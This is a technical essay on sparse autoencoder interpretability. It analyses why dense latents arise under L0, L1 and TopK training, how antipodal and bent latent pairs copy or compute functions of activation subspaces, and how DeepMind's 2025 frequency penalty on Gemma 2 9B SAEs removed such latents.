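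The difference arises because the rare feature has larger activations when it is present, so the penalty offsets a smaller share of the reduction in reconstruction error. If the rare feature were no larger than a typical activation in the dense direction, it would lose about as large a share as the dense pair does. The average L1 penalty is λ₁ times the sum, over all latents, of each latent's firing frequency times its average value when it fires. One latent that fires on 30 percent of tokens therefore adds the same penalty as 300 latents that each fire on 0.1 percent, if they all fire equally strongly. So an L1 penalty adds no special penalty for high frequency either.

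SAEs trained with L1 tend to have fewer very dense latents, possibly because L1 encourages training to divide a dense subspace among more latents. Suppose a vector of length r lies halfway between two perpendicular latents. Ignoring shrinkage, representing it with both latents gives an L1 penalty of √2 λ₁r, about 1.41 λ₁r. If the dictionary had a latent pointing along the vector, the penalty would be λ₁r. Each additional latent in the gap lowers the L1 penalty a little and makes its neighbours fire less often. An added latent lowers the L0 penalty only when it lies so close to the vector that a second latent can stay off.

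This explanation is conjecture, but the density histograms in *Jumping Ahead* are consistent with it. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 70, the JumpReLU and TopK histograms had a small separate hump of very frequent latents. The Gated SAE, which does use an L1 penalty, had no such hump, but it had a "shoulder" of latents that fired on 1 to 10 percent of tokens, which the other two did not. Smith and colleagues worried that their own penalty might only be splitting dense latents into several rarer ones that were just as hard to interpret, and said the same could be happening in Gated SAEs.

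A direct test would be to train a JumpReLU SAE with L1 in place of L0. In the online discussion *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers said that this swap worsened the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, with a result that was definitely not significantly better than that of Gated SAEs. The developer guessed that the swap would also remove the high-frequency latents, but the team had not checked.

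### The subspace and its axes

If the activations vary strongly along several directions, those directions form a dense subspace, and the SAE needs a set of axes to describe it. The loss depends strongly on whether the SAE covers this subspace, but only weakly on which axes it uses.

In the extreme case, the activations in a plane follow a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Rotating this distribution doesn't change it, so every pair of perpendicular axes gives the same reconstruction error and L0, and training can settle on any pair.

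Suppose two independent Gaussian signals lie on perpendicular axes, with variances of 16λ and 4λ, and we want to find them separately. If the SAE gives each signal its own antipodal pair of latents, the two pairs together gain 18.39λ per token. If we rotate the latents by 45 degrees, each one responds to an equal mixture of the two signals. The variance along each new axis is 10λ, and the pairs together gain 18.33λ. Mixing the signals completely lowers the gain by about 0.06λ per token, which is less than a single rare latent contributes in the earlier example. The training loss would barely change, but a researcher trying to explain the latents would see four mixtures instead of two separate signals.

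Applying the same rotation to the latents of two rare features that never occur together doubles the number of firings, because two latents have to fire instead of one each time either feature is present. In the dense example, the number rises by only 6 percent, because most of the firings would have happened without the rotation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the general principle that rotating a dense code may leave the reconstruction equally good, so its coordinates need not correspond to stable concepts, and that sparsity breaks much of this symmetry. The training loss can therefore strongly favor keeping an SAE's rare latents separate, but only very weakly favor this for its dense ones.

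Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They argue that dense latents may span the same space as the model's true dense representations without matching their directions. They reason that dense latents are often active together, so combinations of the true directions reconstruct just as well. The reader who questioned DeepMind's penalty raised the same possibility. If dense latents form a basis for a dense subspace, we would expect them to fire often and look uninterpretable at a glance, even if the subspace is meaningful.

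Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of sparse features, which is a less interesting kind of mixture. The loss can reward these too. In another made-up example, 1,000 features are each present on 1 percent of tokens, independently of one another, with a squared size of 11λ. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with one shared direction. About ten are present on an average token, and their contributions along the shared direction add up to a roughly bell-shaped signal with a variance of about 10λ.

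That is nearly the dense direction from before, but now it indicates only that some of these thousand features are present. A pair of latents that copies it gains about 9λ per token, while a latent devoted to one of the features gains only 0.1λ. If the dictionary had room for all 1,000 features, their own latents would gain about 100λ in total and leave little for the pair to add. If it had room for only a few, the pair would gain far more than two latents devoted to single features. So a dense latent can come from a subspace that the model uses densely or from many rare features that the SAE has not separated, and its firing frequency does not distinguish between the two.

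The training loss sometimes favors particular axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises the loss little when the signals are Gaussian, because a weighted sum of Gaussian signals is also Gaussian. But if a signal is exactly zero on many tokens, latents aligned with it can stay off on those tokens, and rotating the axes loses that sparsity. The two position latents that Gao and colleagues found in every SAE together fired on about 75 percent of tokens if they never fired on the same token, and both were off on the rest, so their direction may have been easier to identify than most. For signals closer to Gaussian, SAEs trained from different random seeds could learn nearly the same subspace but divide it into different latents.

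## How dense latents can carry computation that sparsity was meant to exclude

The sparsity constraint is meant to stop an SAE from copying its input without decomposing it. A small group of dense latents can still copy a whole subspace, which often lowers the loss when the subspace has high variance. The same latents can also compute nonlinear functions of their inputs without raising L0. The algebra below comes from a paper only where one is named.

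### Copying a subspace

Take a unit vector u in activation space and let a = u · x be the activation's signed coordinate along it. Give one latent u as both its encoder and its decoder vector, and give another latent −u for both. If all biases and thresholds are zero, the latents take the values ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a). Together they add

ReLU(a) u − ReLU(−a) u = a u

to the reconstruction, because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a for every a. Each latent is a nonlinear function of x, but their sum is linear, and the coordinate comes through unchanged. Only one of the two fires at a time, so the pair costs one unit of L0.

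Together, r pairs on r perpendicular directions output the projection of x onto an r-dimensional subspace and add r to L0. Ten pairs would account for 20 latents in a dictionary of 131,072, or 0.015 percent, and ten of the 60 latents active on an average token. With as many pairs as the activation has dimensions, the SAE would copy its whole input.

The pairs copy whatever the subspace contains. If it contains rare features whose directions overlap, giving those features their own latents would do little to reduce the training loss.

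The sparsity constraint discourages copying only when few features are present compared with the number of dimensions they share. Suppose 100 features share ten dimensions and each is present on 1 percent of tokens. On average one feature is present per token, so separate latents would add about one to the average L0, provided the encoder can tell the features apart. Ten pairs of latents that copy the dimensions could add up to 6.3, since at least one feature is present on 63 percent of tokens and all ten coordinates may then be nonzero. Separate latents therefore give a lower L0, although they need 100 dictionary entries instead of 20. If each feature were present on 20 percent of tokens, separate latents would add about 20 and the pairs at most ten.

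Real latents usually have positive thresholds, so the copy has a gap near a = 0, but the gap matters little if the signal is strong.

Dorrell (2026) proved in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that, for one-dimensional data, this kind of pair is the best code under an L1 penalty, assuming an encoder that always finds the best values. The best code never needs more than two latents, even if the data has a cluster of unusually high values. When the penalty is weak, it needs two if the coordinate is above its minimum on more than half of the data, and one otherwise.

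Gao and colleagues explained the near-opposite latents in GPT-2 small differently, conjecturing that the rarer latent cancels out spurious activations of the denser one. Both would have to fire on the same token, which latents with exactly opposite encoder vectors and no positive biases can never do. Sun and colleagues found that paired dense latents have nearly opposite encoder vectors as well as nearly opposite decoder vectors, so cancellation seems an unlikely explanation for the pairs they studied.

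### Copies that rely on cancellation

An SAE can also copy a coordinate with latents that do fire together. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, construct an example. Suppose the SAE has to reproduce a signal a along a unit vector v. Choose a perpendicular unit vector w and an angle θ, and give two latents the decoder vectors

cos θ v + sin θ w and cos θ v − sin θ w

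When a is positive, both latents fire with the value a / (2 cos θ). Their components along w cancel, leaving exactly a v. Two more latents with the opposite decoder vectors handle negative values of a. This works for any angle θ below 90 degrees and any w perpendicular to v, so there are infinitely many exact solutions.

For the signal alone, the training objective of a TopK SAE with k ≥ 2 does not favour any of these solutions. An L0 penalty favours the antipodal pair, which needs one active latent instead of two. An L1 penalty also favours it, because the two values sum to |a| / cos θ, which is smallest when the latents point along v.

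Delisle and Tan found that SAEs do use this freedom. In the middle layers of the ten language models they studied, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance lay along the first principal component, mostly because of a few enormous values called massive activations. Their TopK SAEs, each with 64 active latents, built this component out of 38 to 106 latents that were only partly aligned with it. Almost none of these latents reappeared in SAEs trained from a different random seed. Only one of the ten dictionaries had two latents closely aligned with the component, as an antipodal pair would require.

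Solutions like this can make a latent look more important than it is. At θ = 80 degrees, removing one of the two active latents causes about eight times as much squared error as removing both, because nothing then cancels the other latent's sideways part. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each of the 50 most important latents, which left the reconstruction along the first principal component intact. This still caused 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole latent.

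On GPT-2, adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared across seeds from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 percent. The number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to 1,307. This is consistent with the conjecture that an L1 penalty divides a strong signal among more latents.

Delisle and Tan selected these latents by direction, not by firing frequency, so the latents are not necessarily dense. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fire almost exclusively on the beginning-of-text token. The experiments are good evidence that SAEs can copy a strong signal without finding a stable decomposition of it, but only indirect evidence about dense latents.

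### When the decoder vectors are not opposite

So far the copies have been linear. Now keep the encoder vectors u and −u but let the decoder vectors be any two unit vectors, d₊ and d₋. Since ReLU(a) = (|a| + a)/2 and ReLU(−a) = (|a| − a)/2, the pair outputs

ReLU(a) d₊ + ReLU(−a) d₋ = a (d₊ − d₋)/2 + |a| (d₊ + d₋)/2

The output now has a part proportional to a and a part proportional to |a|, and no linear function of a can produce the second part. As a increases from negative to positive, the output moves to the origin along one straight line and leaves along another. If c is the cosine of the angle between the decoder vectors, the squared lengths of the two parts are a²(1 − c)/2 and a²(1 + c)/2. The parts are perpendicular, so these add up to the output's squared length, a², and the nonlinear part's share of it is (1 + c)/2.

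| Cosine between the decoder vectors | Linear share | Nonlinear share |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 0% |
| −0.9 | 95% | 5% |
| −0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

Part of the nonlinear share may be unimportant, because |a| has a positive average that the constant b_dec could supply. If a follows a standard normal distribution, that average accounts for 2/π, or 64 percent, of the average squared size of |a|, and the remaining 36 percent varies from token to token.

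Now suppose the activation itself has this shape:

x = a u + |a| v

with u and v perpendicular unit vectors. The data form a V with a right angle at the origin. A pair with encoder vectors u and −u and decoder vectors proportional to u + v and −u + v reconstructs x exactly, with one active latent per token. A linear function of a can't do this. Positive and negative values of a are equally common, so a and |a| are uncorrelated, and the best linear prediction of |a| is just its average. If a is standard normal, that leaves a variance of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, in the v direction.

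We could also describe the same solution as two features that never occur together, one for each arm of the V, each with its own direction and each present on half of all tokens. An SAE could also align its encoder vectors with the arms. The coordinate of x along one arm is then positive when that feature is present and zero when it is absent, so the ReLU changes nothing and the latents only read two features. We can say that a pair *computes* something only if we know that its latents read one coordinate and write a nonlinear function of it in another direction. The sign of this would be encoder vectors that are nearly opposite and decoder vectors that are not.

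Most of the pairs that Sun and colleagues measured, by contrast, are mostly linear copies. For each latent, they multiplied the cosine between its encoder vector and another latent's by the cosine between the two decoder vectors, and took the highest product across all other latents. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens. Neither cosine can exceed 1 in size, so both must be above 0.9 in size. If the decoder vectors point in roughly opposite directions, their cosine is therefore below −0.9, and the nonlinear share is less than 5 percent if we treat the encoder vectors as exactly opposite.

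The score does not rule out nonlinear pairs among the other dense latents. In the V-shaped example with opposite encoder vectors, the decoder vectors are perpendicular, so the product is zero and the two latents would appear unpaired.

### When the loss rewards a nonlinear pair

Training moves the decoder vectors away from exact opposites only if this improves the reconstruction. If the rest of the activation is unrelated to a, opposite vectors are best, since a component in any other direction would add error. They are also best if another component is proportional to a, because both vectors can tilt to capture it and still be opposites. Moving them away from opposites helps only when some other component changes with a at different rates for negative and positive values of a.

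Neurons are an obvious source of such relationships in transformers. A neuron reads a direction in the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result back in another direction. Later layers receive both the original coordinate and a nonlinear function of it, so we might expect some dependence of this kind in most layers, though probably less clean than the V.

With an L0 penalty of λ per firing, we can estimate how much a bent pair saves. Suppose a has a variance s² that is large compared with λ. The SAE has three ways to represent the V:

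- A bent pair costs about λ per token and leaves almost no error.
- A straight pair, with the average of |a| supplied by b_dec, costs the same but leaves an error of about 0.36s².
- A straight pair with a third latent that reads the v direction leaves almost no error but costs about 2λ.

The bent pair therefore saves about λ or 0.36s² per token, whichever is smaller. In the earlier example, where the variance was 10λ, it saves about λ. A latent for a rare feature saved only 0.1λ per token in that example, so bending the pair saves about as much as ten such latents.

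Even a weaker pair, whose decoder vectors have a cosine of −0.9 (the limit implied by Sun and colleagues' score), can save about 0.19λ at the same variance, as much as two of the rare latents. The nonlinear part of a nearly straight pair is small but not necessarily noise.

A wide dictionary can also fit curved data with latents that fire less often. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with different numbers of latents on points from a circle, where one coordinate determines the other up to sign. The SAEs could slightly lower their loss by tiling the circle with more latents, each firing on a shorter arc. Dorrell found that under an L1 penalty, this splitting can continue until each ray of data, measured outward from the best bias, has its own latent. So nonlinear relationships in the activations may produce dense latents in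 a narrow dictionary and rarely firing ones in a wide one.

### Many dense latents as a ReLU network

A larger group of dense latents can do much more than one pair. Suppose S is the set of latents that fire on a token. The SAE's output is then

b_dec + Σ (e_i · x + b_i) d_i, summed over the latents i in S

where e_i and b_i are the encoder vector and bias of latent i. As long as S stays the same, this is an affine function of x, meaning a linear function plus a constant. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) points this out for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. When a latent turns on or off, the output switches to a different affine function. An SAE is therefore an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer, and so is any group of its latents.

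In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) worked out how SAEs divide activation space into regions, each with its own set of active latents. A ReLU or JumpReLU SAE with d latents can have as many as 2^d regions. A plain ReLU SAE's output is continuous across the boundaries between regions, but the output of a JumpReLU or TopK SAE generally jumps there.

Twenty dense latents can have up to 2^20 (1,048,576) activation patterns, each with its own affine map. If each latent fires on half of all tokens, together they add ten to the average L0, the same as ten antipodal pairs. An SAE with an average L0 of 60 would then be using a sixth of its L0 to run a 20-unit ReLU network on every token.

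The number of patterns alone is a poor guide to how nonlinear the group is. Ten exact antipodal pairs (20 latents) have 1,024 patterns, ignoring tokens where a coordinate is exactly zero, but every pattern has the same linear map. The number of patterns also falls if the latents read only a few directions. For example, 20 latents that read a five-dimensional subspace can have at most 21,700 patterns.

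The SAE's million maps also can't be set independently, because they are all built from the same 20 encoder vectors, decoder vectors and biases. Budd and colleagues compared SAEs with an autoencoder that could use a separate affine map in each region. The best such autoencoder performs a separate principal component analysis in each region. It is more accurate than an SAE, but its code values have unrelated meanings in different regions. SAEs trade some accuracy for latents that can keep the same meaning in every region.

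The rest of the dictionary is also part of a ReLU network, and its rare latents have vastly more possible combinations. But a latent that fires on one token in 3,000 changes the output only on those tokens, so a researcher can look for what the tokens have in common. In the group of 20, about ten latents are active on any given token. If their decoder vectors are not arranged in opposite pairs, one latent's contribution may make sense only in combination with the others. A researcher would then have to analyse the group as a small dense network, which is the kind of problem SAEs were supposed to avoid.

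### Transcoders and deeper autoencoders

An SAE is trained to reproduce its own input. A linear map could do this perfectly, and only the sparsity constraint prevents it. The nonlinear part of a dense group therefore helps only by reducing the number of active latents. In the V-shaped example, the v coordinate is already in the activation, and the SAE could use another latent to read it.

A transcoder instead predicts a layer's output from its input, and the output is usually a nonlinear function of the input. Suppose a layer reads a and writes |a| v. The transcoder's input doesn't contain |a|, so the transcoder has to compute it. Two dense latents with encoder vectors u and −u and the same decoder vector v would reproduce the output exactly, with one active latent per token. A linear function of a would explain none of the variation in the output, so the pair's nonlinear share is 100 percent.

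A transcoder could copy neurons from the layer it is meant to explain. If the neurons are plain ReLU units, a latent with a neuron's input and output weights behaves exactly like that neuron and fires as often. Training could favor copying a frequently active neuron with a large effect on the output. The copy would be faithful to what the layer computes, but it would explain nothing, because the transcoder was supposed to replace hard-to-interpret neurons with simpler parts. Antipodal pairs of latents can also reproduce the linear part of the layer. A pair with encoder vectors ±e and decoder vectors ±d outputs (e · x) d, so r pairs can represent any linear map of rank r.

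Adding nonlinear layers to an SAE creates more room for hidden computation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes existing encoders as nearly linear, with the sparsity rule as their only nonlinear step, and cites earlier evidence that such encoders can fail to find good sparse codes even for a fixed dictionary. Its alternative feeds the latents' values back into the encoder and applies the sparsity rule again, five times in all. This gives the encoder more computation for selecting which latents fire, but the decoder can remain a plain sum in which each active latent adds a fixed direction to the output.

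In a standard SAE, increasing a latent's value moves the output in one fixed direction. With a nonlinear decoder, it can move the output along a curve that bends through many directions, although L0 still counts only one active latent. A sufficiently flexible decoder could pack a great deal of information into a few values, so a low L0 would no longer mean that the reconstruction is a sum of a few simple parts.

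A February 2025 experiment tested this design on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The "deep" SAEs had one or two ordinary ReLU layers on each side of the sparse layer, which had 24,576 latents with 128 active per token. In a separate comparison with 12,288 latents, a deep SAE reconstructed activations more accurately than a standard one at the same sparsity, as expected from a more flexible network.

More surprisingly, the deep SAEs' latents scored at least as high as a standard SAE's on automated interpretability. They scored slightly higher on one of the two tests, predicting whether a latent fires anywhere in a passage. The experimenter thought this would be unlikely if SAEs worked *only* because models store features in superposition, since extra nonlinear layers ought to mix the features together again. But the experimenter also suggested a less radical explanation, that the added layers might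 just group features that occur together and then separate them again.

The scoring left out dead latents, and the deep SAEs had more of them, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. A more basic problem is that the scores don't measure what the decoder does with a latent's value. A latent could fire on an easily described set of tokens while its value carried information that the description missed.

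A reader objected that the extra layers would make circuits (the chains of computation researchers trace through a model) harder to follow, because features would combine nonlinearly both before and after the sparse layer. Each SAE would have three nonlinear steps instead of one. The experimenter agreed that this obscured how the latents relate to the rest of the model, but thought it might be acceptable if the latents were more meaningful. The experiment did not examine dense latents separately.

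### The nearest measurements

Dense latents can algebraically carry out nonlinear computation, and doing so would sometimes lower the loss, but how often this happens in trained SAEs is unknown. No published study seems to have measured how much of this computation they carry out. The closest studies measure what SAEs leave out.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) divided the reconstruction error of published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B into a part that is linear in the activation and a part that isn't. For each SAE, they collected about 247,000 activations, used 150,000 of them to fit the best linear map, with a constant, from the activation x to the error x − x̂, and tested the map on the rest.

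The map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, which was more than Engels and colleagues had expected. They took this to mean that SAEs mostly miss some large linear subspaces, and suggested adding a small dense channel to capture them.

At a fixed L0, SAEs with larger dictionaries had less linearly predictable error. The nonlinear error stayed about the same across a wide range of dictionary sizes in the middle layers of both Gemma models, and fell slightly in some other layers. Engels and colleagues extrapolated the trends for one layer of Gemma 2 9B and predicted that some linear error would remain even with extremely large dictionaries.

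They proposed that the linear part consists mostly of features that the SAE has not learned yet, along with dense structure in the activations, and that the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear part. To test this, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, so that they knew what the features were, and added noise either to these activations or to the SAE's output. Their estimate of dense structure had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise in the activations, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise in the output. The method can therefore separate the two sources when the activations are a sparse sum plus random noise, but real dense structure may not resemble random noise.

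The nonlinear part also seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features. A new SAE trained on it left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for one trained on the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. A stronger method for choosing the latents' values reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed the nonlinear part.

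This nonlinear error is, apart from its sign, the part of the SAE's output x̂ that is not linear in x. The error is x − x̂, and x is a linear function of itself, so whatever a linear map of x can't predict in the error must come from x̂. In this sense Engels and colleagues measured how nonlinear SAEs are, though for all latents together.

But the method cannot detect *successful* nonlinear computation. A bent pair that reconstructs the V exactly leaves no error, because its output on those data equals x and is therefore linear in x, even though the pair computed |a| from a. The nonlinear error only includes cases where the latents' nonlinearity makes the reconstruction wrong. It can therefore be low even when there is a great deal of hidden computation, and it can be high entirely because of rare latents that fire at the wrong times.

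In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's remaining error from the latents' values. The second network had a linear part and a part based on products of pairs of latents. It reduced the error by 23.4 percent, and the linear part accounted for 95.5 percent of the correction.

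This result may not mean that nonlinear interactions are unimportant, because it comes from one layer of one model and products of pairs are only one kind of interaction. A correction that is linear in the latents' values amounts to giving the same latents different decoder vectors, so much of the improvement may reflect imperfect training of the first SAE. When Claflin trained everything together, the nonlinear part on its own reduced the distortion of the language model's predictions by 8.6 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for the linear part. Neither experiment separated dense latents from rare ones.

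A researcher could test this directly on an existing SAE by fitting the best affine map from the dense latents' pre-activations to the latents' combined output. The variance the map fails to explain is the nonlinear part. The map has to use the pre-activations rather than all of x, because x may already contain the answer, as it does in the V.

Thresholds would complicate the result, because even an antipodal pair with exactly opposite decoder vectors has a gap around zero where neither latent fires, which is a kind of nonlinearity. For a Gaussian signal with a variance of 10λ, the gap accounts for less than 1 percent of the output's variance. At a variance of λ, where each latent fires on 16 percent of tokens, it accounts for about 20 percent, although the pair computes nothing of interest.

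To tell the difference, the researcher could replace the dense latents' output with the affine map's and remeasure the reconstruction error. For the thresholded pair with a variance of λ, the error along that direction would fall from about 0.20λ to 0.04λ, because the map fills in the gap. For a bent pair on V-shaped data, the error would rise from almost zero to 0.36 times the variance of *a*.

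## March 2025: penalising high firing frequency

The simplest way to get rid of dense latents is to penalise them during training. Google DeepMind's team tried this in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, part of a longer post published on 26 March 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The post's main experiment tested classifiers for detecting harmful requests to a chat model. Classifiers using the raw activations did this almost perfectly, while those using a few SAE latents did worse on unfamiliar kinds of request. Partly for this reason, the team shifted its effort away from basic SAE research. It shared the work on dense latents as a proof of concept, though it used a modified version of the penalty later that year.

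### A penalty that grows with frequency

Averaged over a batch, the ordinary L0 penalty is λ Σ ω_i, where ω_i is the firing frequency of latent i, so the spread of the frequencies makes no difference. Smith and colleagues replaced it with

λ Σ_i ω_i (1 + ω_i/ω₀)

The 1 in the brackets gives the L0 penalty as before, and the other term adds ω_i²/ω₀. The two contributions are equal when ω_i = ω₀, a frequency that the researcher chooses before training. The penalty on a latent that fires much less often than ω₀ is almost exactly the L0 penalty. Once a latent fires much more often than ω₀, doubling its frequency roughly quadruples its penalty.

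The penalty for a firing now depends on how often the latent fires on other tokens, unlike under any of the standard sparsity rules. Differentiating the total penalty shows that one more firing adds λ(1 + 2ω_i/ω₀). With ω₀ = 0.1, that is 1.007λ for a latent that fires on one token in 3,000 and 7λ for one that fires on 30 percent of tokens. An isolated latent should fire when its squared activation a² exceeds this amount, so the dense latent should stay off unless a² is above 7λ.

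Smith and colleagues considered a simpler penalty, λ Σ ω_i², which has no ω₀ to choose. They rejected it because of what it does to rare latents. For a dictionary of M latents with mean frequency ω̄,

Σ ω_i² = M (ω̄² + Var(ω))

At a fixed mean, minimising this penalty minimises the variance of the frequencies, which pushes latents towards the mean from both sides. One more firing adds 2λω_i to the penalty, which is 900 times as much for a latent that fires 30 percent of the time as for one that fires one time in 3,000. Rare latents could fire more often with almost no added penalty, and the histogram would lose its low end as well as its high end. That would defeat the purpose of an SAE, since a latent for Arabic script should fire about as often as Arabic script appears. Keeping the linear term ensures that every firing adds at least λ to the penalty.

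Older penalties that pull each unit's average activation towards a target have a similar problem by design, because they reward units below the target for activating more. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) lists these penalties as a common alternative to L1. The DeepMind penalty has no target and never rewards a latent for firing more.

### The trial on Gemma

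The team used instruction-tuning data to train SAEs with 131,000 latents from scratch on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, which Google tuned to follow instructions. They wanted to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10 percent of tokens, so they tried ω₀ = 0.1 and ω₀ = 0.01. They compared the results with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

The penalty largely eliminated the dense latents. The rest of the histogram kept its shape, particularly with ω₀ = 0.1. As Smith and colleagues expected, reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard L0 penalty, because training no longer minimised L0 directly. The new SAEs still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

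In a 2024 footnote, Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought it plausible that Gated SAEs were already close to the best accuracy possible without high-frequency latents. If that were right, removing a JumpReLU SAE's dense latents should have lowered its accuracy to about that of a Gated SAE. The penalised JumpReLU SAE lost some accuracy but apparently stayed ahead. So most of JumpReLU's advantage doesn't seem to require latents that fire more than 10 percent of the time, although it could still depend on the directions those latents represented, if other latents now represent them.

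### Weighting interpretability by frequency

The team also wanted to know whether the new SAEs were easier to interpret. The usual measure is the average automated interpretability score, with every latent weighted equally. Dense latents hardly affect this average because there are so few of them.

Smith and colleagues illustrated the problem with an extreme case in which a dictionary has many more latents (M) than the activation has dimensions (N). Of these latents, M − N each detect one specific pair of adjacent words, and the other N together copy the whole input. The reconstruction is perfect, and nearly every latent has an obvious meaning. But the word-pair latents add nothing beyond the copy, so the dictionary explains almost nothing about the activation.

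For Gemma 2 9B, N is 3,584. If the word-pair latents score 1 and the copying latents score 0, the ordinary average for a dictionary of 131,072 is 0.97. The team's alternative is to weight each latent's score s_i by its firing frequency:

Σ ω_i s_i / Σ ω_i

The weighted average is the average score of a randomly chosen firing, so it measures how interpretable the active latents are on a typical token. In the extreme dictionary, only one word-pair latent can fire on a token. If all 3,584 copying latents fire too, the weighted average is about 0.0003.

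The two averages also differ for SAEs that people would train, which don't have thousands of active latents per token. The dictionary in the earlier example has an L0 of 60 and 80 dense latents that each fire on 20 percent of tokens. Raising the scores of all 80 from 0 to 1 would raise the ordinary average by 0.0006 and the weighted average by 0.27.

With this weighting, a few dozen latents can dominate the result. The weights also depend on the text, so the same SAE can score differently on chat transcripts and web pages.

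The team scored the latents with the usual method, in which a language model explains each latent and then predicts its activity. The model estimated the latent's peak activation in unlabelled sequences, and the score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values. The score therefore depends on how strongly the latent fires as well as whether it fires.

The ordinary averages showed no clear pattern, with Gated and TopK SAEs slightly ahead and the JumpReLU versions slightly behind. In the weighted averages, the SAEs with the new penalty tended to do better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs seemed to have the best scores at low L0. Within each SAE, latents that fired more often generally scored lower, but the SAEs with ω₀ = 0.01 had some relatively frequent latents that scored well at every level of sparsity.

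For most SAEs, the weighted average fell as L0 rose, as we would expect if sparser codes have cleaner latents. With the new penalty, it fell and then rose beyond a certain L0. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation and did not investigate. Part of the reason may be that the penalty limits dense latents' share of the firings, which usually grows with L0. That could keep the average from falling, but it wouldn't make it rise. The rise is even more surprising because λ multiplies both parts of the penalty. If researchers raise L0 by lowering λ, they also weaken the pressure against dense latents, which should reduce the penalty's benefits.

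### Does the penalty only split the latents?

Smith and colleagues worried that the penalty might turn one opaque latent into several rarer ones that were just as opaque, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". Suppose several latents share a dense latent's decoder vector and divide its tokens among themselves, so that exactly one of them fires wherever the original did. Neither the reconstruction nor L0 changes, but the new penalty falls:

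| Latents | L0 penalty | New penalty, ω₀ = 0.1 | New penalty, ω₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at 50% | 0.5λ | 3λ | 25.5λ |
| 5 at 10% | 0.5λ | 1λ | 5.5λ |
| 50 at 1% | 0.5λ | 0.55λ | 1λ |
| 500 at 0.1% | 0.5λ | 0.505λ | 0.55λ |

With ω₀ = 0.1, the penalty per token is 0.5 × (1 + 5)λ = 3λ for the single latent and 5 × 0.1 × (1 + 1)λ = 1λ for the five. The split therefore saves 2λ and uses four extra dictionary entries. In the earlier worked example, a latent for a rare feature gained about 0.1λ per token, so four of those would gain only 0.4λ. If each extra entry must save at least 0.1λ, splitting is worthwhile until there are five latents at 10 percent each, or 16 at about 3 percent if ω₀ = 0.01. Either split would bring the count of latents above 10 percent to zero without making the activation any easier to understand.

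The encoder must be able to divide up the tokens, but this may not be difficult. Suppose some direction in the activation has a fixed positive value on computer code and is zero elsewhere. A large multiple of that direction can be added to a latent's encoder vector, and the latent's bias lowered by the amount this adds on code. The two changes cancel on code, so the latent behaves as before, but on other text only the lower bias remains, which keeps the latent off. Other latents could be restricted to dialogue, news and so on in the same way.

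The penalty can't produce such a split directly because, like the L0 penalty, it acts only on the thresholds. It can make a dense latent fire less often by raising its threshold. Reconstruction error then increases on the tokens where the latent no longer fires, and training to reduce that error may cause other latents to fire on them instead.

Raising thresholds alone would not always remove a dense latent. In the earlier Gaussian example, an antipodal pair represented a direction with variance 10λ, and each latent fired on 38 percent of tokens. If only the thresholds change, the new penalty lowers this rate to 23 percent with ω₀ = 0.1 and to about 9 percent with ω₀ = 0.01. At 9 percent, the pair misses 39 percent of the variance along its direction. With ω₀ = 0.1, each latent fires on less than 10 percent of tokens only if the variance is less than about 1.8λ.

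Real activations are messier than this, but the dense latents mostly disappeared with little loss of accuracy, so other latents probably came to represent much of the same information. These could be fragments of the old latents, or they could represent many rare features that a dense latent had lumped together, which would be an improvement.

The histogram can't show which of these happened. At a fixed L0, the firing frequencies add up to the same total with or without the penalty, so other latents must make up any firings that the dense latents lose. In the dictionary with 80 dense latents, those latents account for 16 firings per token. If fragments that each fire on 5 percent of tokens took over these firings, there would be 320 of them, or 0.24 percent of the dictionary, which would be easy to miss in a histogram. If the firings were spread evenly over the other latents instead, each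 would fire about 36 percent more often, a small shift on a logarithmic axis that covers several powers of ten.

The weighted interpretability scores are better evidence. If a latent that fires 50 percent of the time splits into five that each fire 10 percent of the time, all with the original's score, the weighted average doesn't change, because the five together have the same weight as the original. Splitting latents into ones that are just as hard to interpret therefore can't explain an improvement over standard JumpReLU SAEs.

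But the pieces might score higher without being any more meaningful. A piece that fires only on code is easy to describe as "fires on code", which helps predict which sequences activate it. The latent's value on code could still be as hard to explain as before. Part of the score would then come from the boundary the split introduced rather than from any insight into the original signal.

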